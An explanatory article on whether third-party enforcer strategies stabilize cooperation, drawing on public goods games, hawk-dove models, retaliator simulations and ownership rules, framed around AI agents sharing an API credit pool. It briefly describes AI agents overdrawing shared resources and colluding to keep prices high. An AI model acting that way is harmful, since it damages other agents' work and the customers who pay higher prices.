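# Third-party enforcer strategies and whether they stabilize cooperation among artificial agents

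## What an enforcer strategy is and what it is meant to solve

An enforcer is an agent whose strategy includes penalizing agents that break a rule. Biologists and economists have studied such strategies for more than fifty years, in simulated animals and in people playing for money, and computer scientists now study them in AI systems. The penalty may stop an agent that would otherwise gain by cheating, but the enforcer usually loses something by imposing it.

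*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, works through the case of a company that gives a team of AI agents one pool of API credits, which are prepaid calls to an outside software service. The pool refills once a day. Each agent does its own job best by calling the service whenever a call helps, and no agent gains by holding back. The pool runs out well before it refills, and then every agent's work stalls, even if that agent used little. The company could then add an agent that has its own budget and loses nothing when the pool runs out. This agent can see that one of the others takes far more than its share and can fine it, but each fine uses up some of the new agent's own budget.

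An agent that stays within its share cooperates, because it gives up something for itself and the group does better. The agent that overdraws defects, because it takes the option that is better for itself and worse for the others. If an agent whose work stalled fines the heavy user, that is second-party punishment, because the overdraw harmed the punisher. A fine from the agent with its own budget is third-party punishment, because that agent was not harmed. Both punishers are enforcers. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which agents harvest a resource that regrows between rounds and may penalize another agent at a loss to themselves.

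Reid and colleagues argue against relying on agents built to hold back. An organisation whose agents respect the shared resource, they say, soon loses out to organisations whose agents do not, and agents that see others overdraw may respond by drawing more themselves. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of shared fisheries and pastures, most groups of language models failed to preserve the resource, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts. People have sometimes done better by using monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated offences.

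That doesn't explain why anyone but the victim should punish. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, pointed out that many violations hurt nobody in particular. A worker who shirks in a large team harms each colleague very little, so no colleague has much reason to act. Groups could therefore enforce very few rules if only victims punished.

### What withholding gains and what punishing costs

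Economists usually study this problem with the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who ran the game with language models, give the payoff of agent i as

(e − cᵢ) + α·Σc/N

where e is what each agent starts with, cᵢ is what agent i contributes, Σc is the sum of all contributions, N is the number of agents and α is the factor by which the pot grows before the members share it equally. The factor lies between 1 and N. Because α is above 1, the group gains from every token in the pot, and because α is below N, the agent that put the token in gets back less than a token.

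With four agents, 20 tokens each and α = 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.4 to every member. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one agent withholds its tokens while the other three contribute, it keeps its 20 and receives 24 from the pot, ending with 44, which is 12 more than if it had contributed. The other three end with 24 each, 8 fewer than under full contribution.

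Now suppose members can punish each other at the rate Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, where each token spent takes three from the target. Spending four tokens would cancel the free rider's gain of 12, and spending five would leave it worse off than if it had contributed.

| What happens in the round | Free rider | Punisher | Each other contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | – | – | 32 | 128 |
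| Nobody contributes | 20 | – | – | 80 |
| One withholds, nobody punishes | 44 | – | 24 | 116 |
| One withholds, one contributor spends 5 | 29 | 19 | 24 | 96 |

Punishing makes the round worse for the group, by 20 tokens. It can only pay off later. If the free rider contributes in the next round, every contributor goes from 24 back up to 32, and the punisher has recovered its 5 tokens with 3 to spare. But the other two contributors gain the full 8 and paid nothing. Each of them does best if somebody else punishes, and if they all reason like that, nobody does. An agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others is a second-order free rider. (All three contributors here are victims, so this is second-party punishment. A third party has even less reason to pay, since the 8 tokens never reach it.)

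### Whether enforcers can last

The other standard game, hawk-dove, is about fighting. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps on until it is injured or the opponent backs down, and an injury costs C. A dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. The payoffs to the animal named in the left column, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets them out, are:

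| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

When the harm from injury (C) exceeds the value of the resource (V), neither type can take over, because a hawk among doves wins every contest, and a dove among hawks gets nothing, which is still better than the hawks' average loss. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk expects p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove expects (1 − p)V/2, and the two are equal when p = V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, 40% of the population are hawks and the average payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 in a population of doves, because hawks injure each other in fights. Models of animal contests also include enforcers of a kind, such as the retaliator, which fights conventionally until attacked dangerously and then fights dangerously too, and the bourgeois strategy, which fights only for what it already owns.

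To say which strategies survive in such games, biologists use the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that a rare alternative cannot displace once it is common. Write π(x|y) for the payoff of playing x against y. A strategy σ is an ESS if, for every alternative μ, one of these holds:

- π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ), so a rare newcomer does worse against the common strategy than the common strategy does against itself; or
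- π(σ|σ) = π(μ|σ) and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ), so the newcomer does equally well at first, but the common strategy beats it in the encounters that involve newcomers.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, added the tie-breaking condition because a newcomer that does as well as the common strategy is not selected against and may spread. The hawk-dove mixture is stable only because it meets this condition. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent that plays hawk with probability V/C, but the mixture does better against any newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind.

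An enforcer strategy that only contributes and punishes free riders is not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). In a population where everyone follows it, nobody free rides, so nobody has to punish. A newcomer that contributes but never punishes therefore earns the same as the enforcers, both against them and against its own kind, and such newcomers can become common by chance. When a free rider does appear, the newcomers earn more than the enforcers, because only the enforcers give up some of their payoff to punish. Something further has to keep enforcers in the population.

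Maynard Smith also noted that a game can have more than one ESS, in which case the starting mix decides where the population ends up. Universal withholding is stable. One enforcer that contributes its 20 tokens among three agents that withhold gets 8 back. Punishing all three enough to make them contribute would take 15 tokens, leaving the enforcer at −7, when it would have had 20 by withholding too. An enforcer strategy may therefore be unable to spread when it is rare, even if it protects cooperation quite well once it is common.

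### Collusion and escalation

Even if enforcement keeps agents cooperating, whether that is desirable depends on how it affects outsiders. When agents share a credit pool sensibly, they gain and no outsider loses. Sellers that refrain from undercutting one another also gain from cooperating, but their customers pay higher prices. Cooperation among some agents at the expense of outsiders is called collusion. Reid and colleagues observe that the company deploying a colluding agent typically profits from the collusion, so it has little reason of its own to stop it. A seller that punishes a price-cutter is using the same strategy as the agent in the credit-pool example that fines a heavy user. The sellers' profits alone would not distinguish the two cases, so judging enforcement also requires counting its effect on customers.

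Escalation is a sequence of sanctions or attacks in which each is a response to the last and stronger than it. For example, an offender takes three tokens from the enforcer in revenge for a fine, the enforcer takes six in return, and the offender then takes ten. A fine that the offender accepts is not escalation, however large. Biologists use the word a little differently. Maynard Smith calls fighting "escalated" if it can cause serious injury, as opposed to ritualized contests of pushing or display, so a single dangerous attack is enough.

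How likely an agent is to punish, or to avoid punishment, also depends on where its strategy comes from. A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. It starts with no knowledge of any rule, and learns to punish or to avoid punishment only if doing so has tended to raise its reward. A language-model agent is a large language model inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act and observe the result. It reads the rules of the game as text and can punish in the first round, based on what it learned in training.

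### Third parties in the laboratory

Judging whether an enforcer helped requires checking whether cooperation rose, whether the total payoff rose after subtracting the losses from punishment to both the punisher and the punished, and who could misuse the power to punish. Cooperation can rise while the total payoff falls, because agents can lose more through punishment than they gain by cooperating.

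Fehr and Fischbacher ran the best-known human test. Sixty-six students in Zurich played a dictator game in groups of three. Player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend them to punish A, with each point spent reducing A's total by three. They played once and anonymously, so C had nothing to gain from punishing, in money or reputation. C also had to state in advance how much to deduct for every amount A might give, which let the experimenters observe reactions even to gifts that few people made.

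At each level of giving below an equal split, roughly 60% of the third parties punished. When A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average to take away 42, and the amount they spent fell steadily to about zero as the gift approached 50. People will evidently pay to enforce a rule on behalf of a stranger, but how many will do so varies with the set-up. In a later dictator game, reported in *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment*, third parties punished only 33.7% of unfair demands, and 26.1% where the available punishment was harshest.

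The result suggests at most a small gain in cooperation. The players A gave 24.5 points on average, knowing that C could punish them, while people typically give around 20% of the money in dictator games without a punisher. When A gave nothing, the average punishment destroyed 56 of the 150 points in the game, and there was no later round in which better behaviour could make up for the loss. Punishment can also benefit cooperation by influencing onlookers, which the point totals don't measure. *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) found that people who had watched a third party punish an unfair split were more convinced that such splits are unusual and unacceptable than people who had watched the victim punish. Watching a third party punish also did more to make people share.

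Fehr and Fischbacher also tested cooperation with a prisoner's dilemma, which is in effect a public goods game for two. Each player held 10 points and could keep them or pass them to the other, in which case the experimenters tripled them. If both cooperated, each got 30, and if both defected, each kept 10. A defector paired with a cooperator got 40, and the cooperator got nothing. Of 24 third parties, 11 punished a defector whose partner had cooperated, but only 5 punished when both had defected. They seem to have been punishing players for taking advantage of a cooperator rather than for defection itself. Only one or two of the 24, depending on what the partner had done, punished a cooperator, which is known as antisocial punishment. In a follow-up with 94 people, about 15% did.

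That follow-up compared third parties with victims. Victims spent an average of 8.4 points punishing a defector, which took away about 25 points. Defecting gained only 10, so this punishment made it a clear loss. Third parties spent 3.1 points on a defector whose partner had cooperated, which took away about 9. After all deductions, the defector ended with 30.7 points, compared with 28.3 for cooperating. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that enforcing the norm takes more than one third party, and thought that several are often present in real life. At the rate they measured, two would have been enough if each kept punishing even when it could leave the punishment to the other. The experiment could not test that because each defector faced only one punisher.

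## Retaliators in the 1973 simulation of animal contests

The retaliator, the first enforcer that biologists studied, fights back only for itself, unlike the students in Zurich, who punished on behalf of strangers. It came out of an attempt to explain why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that a species whose members kept injuring each other would not last. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce such elaborate restraint, and looked for a way that restraint could benefit the individual animal.

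The idea tested in the simulation has a military background. According to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), social scientists of the Cold War had argued that mutual threats of retaliation could keep two states out of a ruinous war. George Price knew this work well and had a contract for a book on the Cold War, which he never finished. In 1968 he sent *Nature* a manuscript about antlers and combat. The journal rejected it as too long, but the reviewer, John Maynard Smith, was impressed, and the two published a computer simulation together in 1973.

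### How the simulated contests worked

Two animals take turns. On each turn an animal can make a conventional move, such as wrestling or a threat display, or a dangerous one, such as a bite. It can also retreat, which ends the contest and makes the opponent the winner. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. All the animals fight equally well and remember nothing of earlier contests, so they differ only in which of five strategies they follow:

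- **Mouse** never makes a dangerous move. If the opponent makes one, Mouse retreats before it can suffer a serious injury. Otherwise it keeps up conventional moves until the contest reaches a set length.
- **Hawk** makes only dangerous moves, until it suffers a serious injury or the opponent retreats.
- **Bully** makes dangerous moves against an opponent that fights conventionally. If the opponent makes a dangerous move, Bully switches to a conventional one, and after a second dangerous move it retreats.
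- **Retaliator** opens conventionally, then answers conventional moves with conventional moves and dangerous moves with dangerous ones.
- **Prober-Retaliator** behaves like Retaliator, except that when it opens, or after a conventional move by the opponent, it has a 5% chance of trying a dangerous move. If the opponent hits back, it returns to conventional moves. If not, it presses on with dangerous ones.

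Maynard Smith and Price print the moves of one contest between two Prober-Retaliators. For eleven turns both fight conventionally. On the twelfth, one makes a dangerous move, the other hits back, and both return to conventional fighting. On the twentieth, the same animal makes another dangerous move and its opponent retreats. Since an uninjured Prober-Retaliator always hits back, the second dangerous move must have caused a serious injury.

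Winning is worth 60 points, retreating uninjured 0 and a serious injury −100. An animal that is only scratched by a dangerous move loses 2 points. Each animal without a serious injury also gets points for the time and energy it saved, from 20 after a very short contest to 0 after one of maximum length. The points stand for the contest's effect on how many offspring the animal will have.

### Why Hawk fails and Retaliator holds

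The five strategies make fifteen pairings, counting each strategy against itself, and Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests of each. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left when it meets the strategy at the top.

| | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator | Mouse | Bully | Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 57.1 | −22.3 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 26.9 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 | −20.1 |
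| Mouse | 29.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Bully | 11.9 | 11.2 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 4.9 |
| Hawk | −18.1 | −18.9 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −19.5 |

Most of these numbers are easy to check roughly. A Hawk that meets a Mouse wins at once and gets 60 for winning plus 20 for saved time, a total of 80. Two Mice never hurt each other or save any time, so each averages about half of 60. When two Hawks meet, one wins 60 and the other loses 100, an average of −20 before scratches and saved time.

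Reading down a strategy's column shows whether it is stable once it is common, because nearly every opponent then uses that strategy. In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5, while a Mouse gets 19.5 by running away and a Bully gets 4.9. Both will have more offspring than the Hawks, so Hawk is not stable. Mouse isn't stable either, since Hawk, Bully and Prober-Retaliator all earn far more against a Mouse than the 29.0 another Mouse would. Bully is also unstable, because every strategy except Mouse does better against Bullies than Bully does.

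No strategy averages more than 29.0 against Retaliators. A Hawk wins about half its fights with them but averages −18.1, because every fight continues until one animal is badly hurt. Prober-Retaliator comes closest at 26.9. It is nearly stable itself, because only Retaliator does better against it, averaging 23.1 to Prober-Retaliator's 21.9.

Enforcement therefore keeps contests peaceful in a population of Retaliators, and it doesn't lower their payoffs because no animal attacks. A Retaliator that meets a Hawk, however, averages −22.3. This is worse than the Hawk's result, because the Hawk always strikes first, and 41.8 points below what a Mouse would have averaged by leaving. Hawks still die out because almost every animal they meet is a Retaliator, while Retaliators rarely meet Hawks.

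Fighting back against a Bully, however, benefits the Retaliator immediately because the Bully backs down. The Retaliator averages 57.1 against a Bully, compared with 19.5 for a Mouse.

### How Mice undermine a population of Retaliators

Mouse earns 29.0 against Retaliator, the same as Retaliator earns against itself. Later in the same article, Maynard Smith and Price state that a strategy in such a tie is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) only if it earns more against its rival than the rival earns against itself. Retaliator fails this condition because it and Mouse both earn 29.0 against Mouse. Maynard Smith and Price still call Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better.

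The tie matters because nothing stops Mice from becoming common by chance, and their presence makes attacking profitable again. Let m be the share of Mice in a population that otherwise consists of Retaliators. A Retaliator earns 29 whichever it meets. A rare Prober-Retaliator earns 56.7 against Mice and 26.9 against Retaliators, so it breaks even when

29 = 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m)

which gives m = 2.1/29.8, or about 7%. Above that share Prober-Retaliators spread, and Maynard Smith and Price expected them to replace Retaliators as the main type. The same calculation for the other attackers puts the threshold at about 25% Mice for Bully and 48% for Hawk. Seven per cent is not many. Maynard Smith and Price point out that a real population always contains young, old, sick and injured animals that behave like Mice whatever their genes.

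Occasional attackers can also break the tie between Mice and Retaliators. If the attackers are Hawks, Mice do better and become more common. If they are Bullies, Retaliators do better.

Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, modeled the five strategies over time with equations in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. In their model, any mixture of Mice and Retaliators stays constant until something disturbs it. A mixture with few Mice resists small numbers of attackers, but random fluctuations can raise the share of Mice until one of the attacking strategies invades. The population may then go through a cycle that ends with Retaliators in the majority again. Based on the 1973 payoffs, the last part of such a cycle could occur because a Mouse earns only 17.2 among Prober-Retaliators,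 so Mice become rare, and without Mice to exploit, Prober-Retaliators lose ground to Retaliators.

Schuster and colleagues found one case without this problem. If the resource is worth less than the time the animals waste contesting it, the population settles on a mixture of Bullies and Retaliators and returns to it after a disturbance.

### A second stable population, without Retaliators

In 1975 Gale and Eaves corrected the simulation's conclusion in a different way. As Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, report, they pointed out that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is stable too. The 1973 table bears them out. If h is the share of Hawks, the two strategies earn the same when

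−19.5h + 74.6(1 − h) = 4.9h + 41.5(1 − h)

so h is about 58%, and both average 20.4. A Mouse in this population would earn 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator only 11.4. None of them can get in.

The average payoff in this population is 20.4 instead of 29.0, and in about a third of all contests two Hawks fight until one is seriously injured. Enough Retaliators would end the violence, but with Hawks and Bullies in these proportions, Retaliators get higher payoffs than both only once they make up roughly 35% of the population, because below that they meet too many Hawks. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that the behaviour of a species' ancestors would decide which of the two stable patterns it reached, even if the weapons and the prizes were the same.

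Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* summarizes a separate analysis of the game with four strategies. Retaliator came out best, but only as a weak attractor, meaning that populations near it are not reliably drawn back to it. Zeeman attributed this to the game, in which tiny changes to the payoffs can alter the course of evolution. When he modified the game to remove that sensitivity, Retaliator became a proper attractor, but to his surprise a competing attractor also appeared, which was again the mixture of Hawks and Bullies. He thought this mixture might be relevant to how pecking orders evolve.

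Later authors often use a simpler game with only Hawks, Doves and Retaliators, in which a Dove corresponds roughly to a Mouse. Retaliator looks weaker still in that version. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* (Kleshnina, McKerral and colleagues, 2022) applies the game to microbes and gives its ESS as a mixture of Hawks and Doves. With a resource worth 4 and an injury costing 10, as in the hawk-dove example earlier, that mixture is 40% Hawks and everyone averages 1.2. A Retaliator in that population would average zero (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3), because it shares with Doves for 2 points but fights Hawks for −3, where a Dove would run. Doves can also still spread by drift in a population of Retaliators. Kleshnina and colleagues add that the outcome may change if individuals sometimes carry out the wrong behaviour.

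The 1973 simulation therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Maynard Smith and Price made. Retaliation can hold off attackers once most animals practise it, provided that something keeps the number of Mice down. The simulation doesn't show that retaliation would become common in the first place.

### When the threat of retaliation fails

Retaliation deters only if the victim is still able to fight after the first blow. Suppose a Hawk attacks a Retaliator and each dangerous move causes a serious injury with probability p. The Hawk wins at once with probability p. If it misses, the Retaliator strikes, and if that misses too, they are back where they started. The Hawk's overall chance of winning is

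p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1/(2 − p)

When each attack has a 10% chance of causing serious injury, as in the simulation, the animal that attacks first wins 53% of the time, so going first hardly helps. When the chance of injury is 90%, the first attacker wins 91% of the time. Counting only wins and injuries, a Hawk then averages about 45 points against a Retaliator, compared with 29 for a peaceful contest. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of injury passes about 76%, or a somewhat lower figure if the points for saved time are included.

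Maynard Smith and Price wrote that raising the injury chance to 90% would favour "Pre-emptive Strike" policies and make Hawk an ESS. However, Hawk would be stable only if such dangerous weapons also hit animals that are trying to leave, in which case a Mouse would average nearly −90. In their simulation, Mouse always escapes before it can be seriously injured. A Mouse that leaves at once gets close to 20, while two Hawks average at most −10 however dangerous their weapons are, so Mice would still invade a population of Hawks. Maynard Smith and Price thought species with such dangerous fighting were probably rare, since it would kill relatives too.

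They noted that deterrence can also fail with the same weapons if retreating becomes as bad as a serious injury, as it would be for an animal that fights once in its life with all its chances of reproducing at stake. If retreat scores −100, Hawk is the best strategy. Raising the penalty for injury to −500, as for a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, makes caution even more advantageous.

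Leimar and McNamara think that whether animals fight dangerously depends mainly on their remaining chances to reproduce, and much less on the threat of retaliation. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, although they are likely to be relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and they injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in the fig. Leimar and McNamara attribute much of the restraint in other species to assessment. Two stags, for example, can find out by roaring or pushing which of them would win a serious fight, which gives the weaker one good reason to leave. The simulation shows that retaliation could produce restraint, but on this evidence retaliation is a poor explanation for why most animals show restraint.

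Maynard Smith and Price observed that if an animal knows in advance that it is facing a Hawk, its best response is to retreat immediately. An ordinary animal would then benefit from faking uncontrollable rage, and after that others would benefit from calling the bluff. A signal that nobody can fake would avoid this problem. They give a possible example in the bull elephant in musth, a periodic state of aggression in which a dark fluid runs down its face. Other elephants keep away from it, and it may rise in rank as a result. An enforcer that can recognize a determined attacker has the same incentive to retreat, and if every enforcer does so, the attacker goes unpunished.

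### Why a Retaliator protects only itself

Retaliators are second-party punishers because they punish only opponents that attack them. A Retaliator cannot intervene when a Hawk attacks a Mouse, because each contest in the simulation involves only two animals and has no observers. It also cannot retaliate for an attack in an earlier contest, so feuds cannot develop.

Mice benefit from Retaliators, which keep Hawks rare by fighting back. In that respect a Mouse is a second-order free rider, since it leaves retaliation to others. But this protection is only indirect, and it does not stop Prober-Retaliator, which tests each opponent and backs off from those that resist. Compared with peaceful behaviour, probing lowers its average payoff against Retaliators only from 29.0 to 26.9 but raises its average against Mice from 29.0 to 56.7, leaving the Mice with 17.2. A Retaliator that also punished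 attacks on Mice might make probing unprofitable, at some further risk of injury to itself, but none of the five strategies does this.

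## Ownership rules and the role of bystanders

A Retaliator keeps the peace by fighting back. In 1976 Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a strategy they called Bourgeois, which instead keeps it with a rule about who gives way. A Bourgeois animal fights like a Hawk if it owns the resource and retreats like a Dove if it is the intruder. When two of them meet, only the owner is ready to fight, so the intruder leaves and neither gets hurt. Nobody has to punish anyone afterwards, but the rule relies on owners being willing to fight.

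### How Bourgeois settles contests

Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its contests and the intruder in the other half, and that owners are no stronger than intruders. As before, V is the value of the resource and C the harm from injury. Against a Bourgeois opponent, the three strategies earn:

| | As owner | As intruder | Average | With V = 4, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V | 0 | V/2 | 2 |
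| Hawk | V | (V − C)/2 | (3V − C)/4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | V/2 | 0 | V/4 | 1 |

A Hawk gains nothing extra as owner, because a Bourgeois intruder would have left anyway. As intruder, it gets into a fight it has only an even chance of winning. A Dove owner shares a resource it could have kept whole.

In a Bourgeois population, Bourgeois earns more than Hawk when V/2 > (3V − C)/4, which simplifies to C > V. It always earns twice as much as Dove, so selection removes Doves, whereas Mice can spread among Retaliators because those two strategies earn the same. Bourgeois is therefore an ESS if the cost of injury exceeds the value of the resource.

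Bourgeois can also get started more easily than Retaliator. In the mixture of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, Hawks and Doves each average 1.2, while Retaliator averages zero. A rare Bourgeois animal averages −1.5 against Hawks and 3 against Doves, or 1.2 overall, so selection doesn't act against it. Bourgeois then spreads once a few Bourgeois animals meet each other, because they average 2 in those contests, while the mixture averages only 0.8 against them.

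### The reverse rule

The calculation would be the same if any other difference that both animals can see replaced ownership. The opposite rule, which biologists call anti-Bourgeois, would also work. Under it, the owner leaves and the intruder takes over. Two anti-Bourgeois animals never fight, and they also average V/2. If an anti-Bourgeois animal meets a Bourgeois one, they fight when the Bourgeois animal is the owner and share when it is the intruder, for an average of (2V − C)/4, or −0.5 in the example. Neither rule can invade the other, and in this simple model whichever is more common at the start displaces the other.

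The reverse rule, under which the first arrival gives way to the newcomer, hardly exists in nature. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species in which researchers had reported it, a social spider and a captive fish called the goldeye. Respect for the first arrival occurs in animals from sea urchins to mammals. Maynard Smith's explanation was that animals following the reverse rule would keep displacing one another and have no time left to breed. This is a reasonable guess, but the hawk-dove game can't confirm it because the game doesn't include breeding time.

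The animals may also disagree about which of them is the owner. An owner that leaves to feed may return to find another animal that believes it has discovered an empty territory. If one intruder in ten makes this mistake, one contest in ten between Bourgeois animals becomes a fight, and with V = 4 and C = 10 their average payoff drops from 2 to 1.5. If about one in six makes it, the rule leaves them no better off than the old mixture of Hawks and Doves.

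In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) found that Bourgeois was stable under a wider range of conditions when intruders sometimes believed themselves to be owners, even though such confusion makes the rule less beneficial. The same was true when animals met repeatedly, but the researchers did not think that mistakes fully explained why the reverse rule is so rare.

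### Intruders with nothing to lose

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) raised a more serious objection, that V and C in the condition C > V depend on how the rest of the population behaves. If everyone respects ownership, an animal that wins a territory will probably keep it for a long time, so winning is worth more. An animal without a territory will probably never get one, so it gives up little by risking its life. Respect for ownership therefore raises V and lowers C, and both changes make the rule less stable.

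Suppose losing a fight means death. An owner can expect T offspring over the rest of its life, and an intruder that walks away can expect F. An intruder that fights an equally strong owner wins half the time, so it averages T/2 offspring. Walking away is better only if F is more than T/2. In the terms of the game, V is T − F and C is F, so this is the condition C > V again. If owners expect six offspring, fighting gives an intruder three on average, so it should leave if it can expect four by waiting and fight if it can expect only one.

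Grafen's argument assumes that territories last for some time, that animals need one to breed, and that vacant ones are rare. None of these holds for the speckled wood butterfly, the standard example of respect for ownership. Males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, but a patch may be gone two hours later while others appear, and some of the mating probably happens elsewhere, so a male that gives way loses little. Grafen also accepted that male lions might settle access to a single female by ownership, since any one female matters little compared with all those a male may mate with. He concluded that Bourgeois can be stable only in fights whose outcome is not very important to the animals.

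Making owners stronger does not help much. An intruder with no other prospect of breeding will fight even with a small chance of winning, so an owner cannot get rid of it by displaying strength. The same limit applies to any enforcer that relies on threats, because a penalty deters only an agent with something left to lose.

Grafen called a rule divisive if it creates a class of animals that will lose for the rest of their lives. Letting the larger adult win is divisive because a small adult stays small. Letting the older animal win is not divisive, because young animals can expect to win when they are older and would risk that by fighting now. A rule favouring the young fails because an old animal can't expect to win later by waiting.

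Owners win most of the contests that biologists observe, which seems to contradict this argument, but Grafen argued that many of those contests are not attempts to take the territory. An animal looking for a vacancy has to provoke owners into showing themselves, and one that means to fight may first test several owners to find the weakest. An observer would record a long series of retreats and perhaps one real fight. Owners may also win the real fights because they are better fighters, in which case their wins would not show that rivals respect ownership itself.

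### When fighting changes the odds

Kokko and colleagues agreed with Grafen that V and C depend on behaviour, but thought he had considered only some of the consequences. Desperation alone does not favour intruders over owners, since an owner that loses its territory is in the same poor position as the intruder. They also pointed out that fights kill competitors, so an animal that avoids fighting has fewer rivals for the next vacancy.

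In their model, every owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and every newborn starts as a "floater", an animal without a territory. Floaters take over territories whose owners have died, and they also visit occupied ones, where they may challenge the owner. Let x be the probability that an owner defends its territory and y the probability that a floater challenges. If owners die at rate a and floaters at rate b from causes other than fighting, each floater visits k occupied territories per unit of time, and the loser of a fight dies with probability d, then the number of floaters per owner settles at

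n = (1 − a)/(b + kdxy)

One of the settings that Kokko and colleagues examined has a = b = 0.5, k = 10 and d = 0.5. If floaters never challenge, there is one floater for every owner, and each finds vacancies at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. If floaters always challenge and owners always defend, there is only one floater for every eleven owners, and a floater that waits instead of challenging finds vacancies at a rate of 8, sixteen times as fast. Waiting is then the better choice for some floaters, so the population moves from constant fighting to partial respect, where owners always defend and floaters challenge only some of the time. With safer fights (d = 0.1), fewer floaters die, so waiting is less beneficial and constant fighting is stable.

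When fights kill floaters, challenges become rarer, so owners keep their territories longer and gain more by defending them. The model therefore produces different behavior in owners and intruders without assuming that owners are stronger.

The reverse rule is still stable wherever full or partial respect is stable, but it is harder for a population to reach. Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fight risks and visiting rates, and started each population with everyone fighting. In 592 cases the population evolved full or partial respect, in 398 it went on fighting, and in 10 it reached the reverse rule. In those 10 cases, owners died from causes other than fighting at, on average, 44 times the rate of floaters, which is hard to imagine in a real species.

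The 592 cases are not an estimate of how many species should respect ownership, since death rates in nature aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 398 cases matter as much, and are mostly populations in which floaters die young and rarely come across a territory, so Grafen's argument about desperate intruders still holds in the fuller model. Kokko and colleagues explain why the reverse rule is missing much better than they answer Grafen's argument.

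They also tested how much strength matters. Strong animals win more fights, so they are more likely to end up as owners. In one example, where the stronger animal always won, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters. Floaters challenged in about 23% of encounters, down from about 40% when strength made no difference. Strength therefore reinforced an existing convention.

### Neighbours who join the fight

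In all of these models, the owner defends its territory alone. A neighbour that helps it is a third-party punisher, because the intruder has taken nothing from the neighbour. Male fiddler crabs sometimes leave their own burrows to help a neighbour.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2009), in *Neighbor intervention*, modelled why an animal might take that risk. Two established neighbours have already settled their boundary. If an intruder replaces one of them, the other has to settle it again, possibly with a stronger opponent. Suppose that this would cost it R, that its help raises the owner's chance of winning from p to q, and that helping costs it h. Helping is worthwhile if

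(q − p)R > h

With R = 5, raising the owner's chance from 50% to 80% is worth 1.5 to the neighbour, so it should help if its expected loss from joining the fight is less than that. If its help would raise the chance only to 60%, it should help only if that expected loss is less than 0.5.

This gives third parties a motive to punish that the Zurich experiments excluded, since those students had nothing to gain by punishing. But it also makes the protection selective. In an experiment that Shaikh-Lesko describes in *Behavior Brief*, Sarah Goodwin and Jeffrey Podos of the University of Massachusetts Amherst placed a fake rival near loudspeakers and played chipping sparrow songs, in which a faster trill signals more aggression. Males crossed into a neighbour's territory to help drive off the newcomer, but only if it was a bigger threat than the neighbour. An aggressive owner facing a milder intruder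 would get no help, even though the intruder is breaking the same rule. If a territory has several neighbours, each would also prefer that another take the risk.

### Bystanders who watch fights

Most bystanders do not join a fight, but they can still affect it if they remember who won, because they may yield to the winner more readily later. Johnstone added such bystanders, called eavesdroppers, to the hawk-dove game without ownership. An eavesdropper never fights on another animal's behalf. It plays dove against an opponent that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost.

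Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the mixture that results. When V = 4 and C = 10, the comparison with the ordinary game is:

| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 40% | 40% |
| Doves | 60% | 14% |
| Eavesdroppers | – | 46% |
| Contests in which both animals fight | 16% | 33% |
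| Average payoff | 1.2 | 0.37 |

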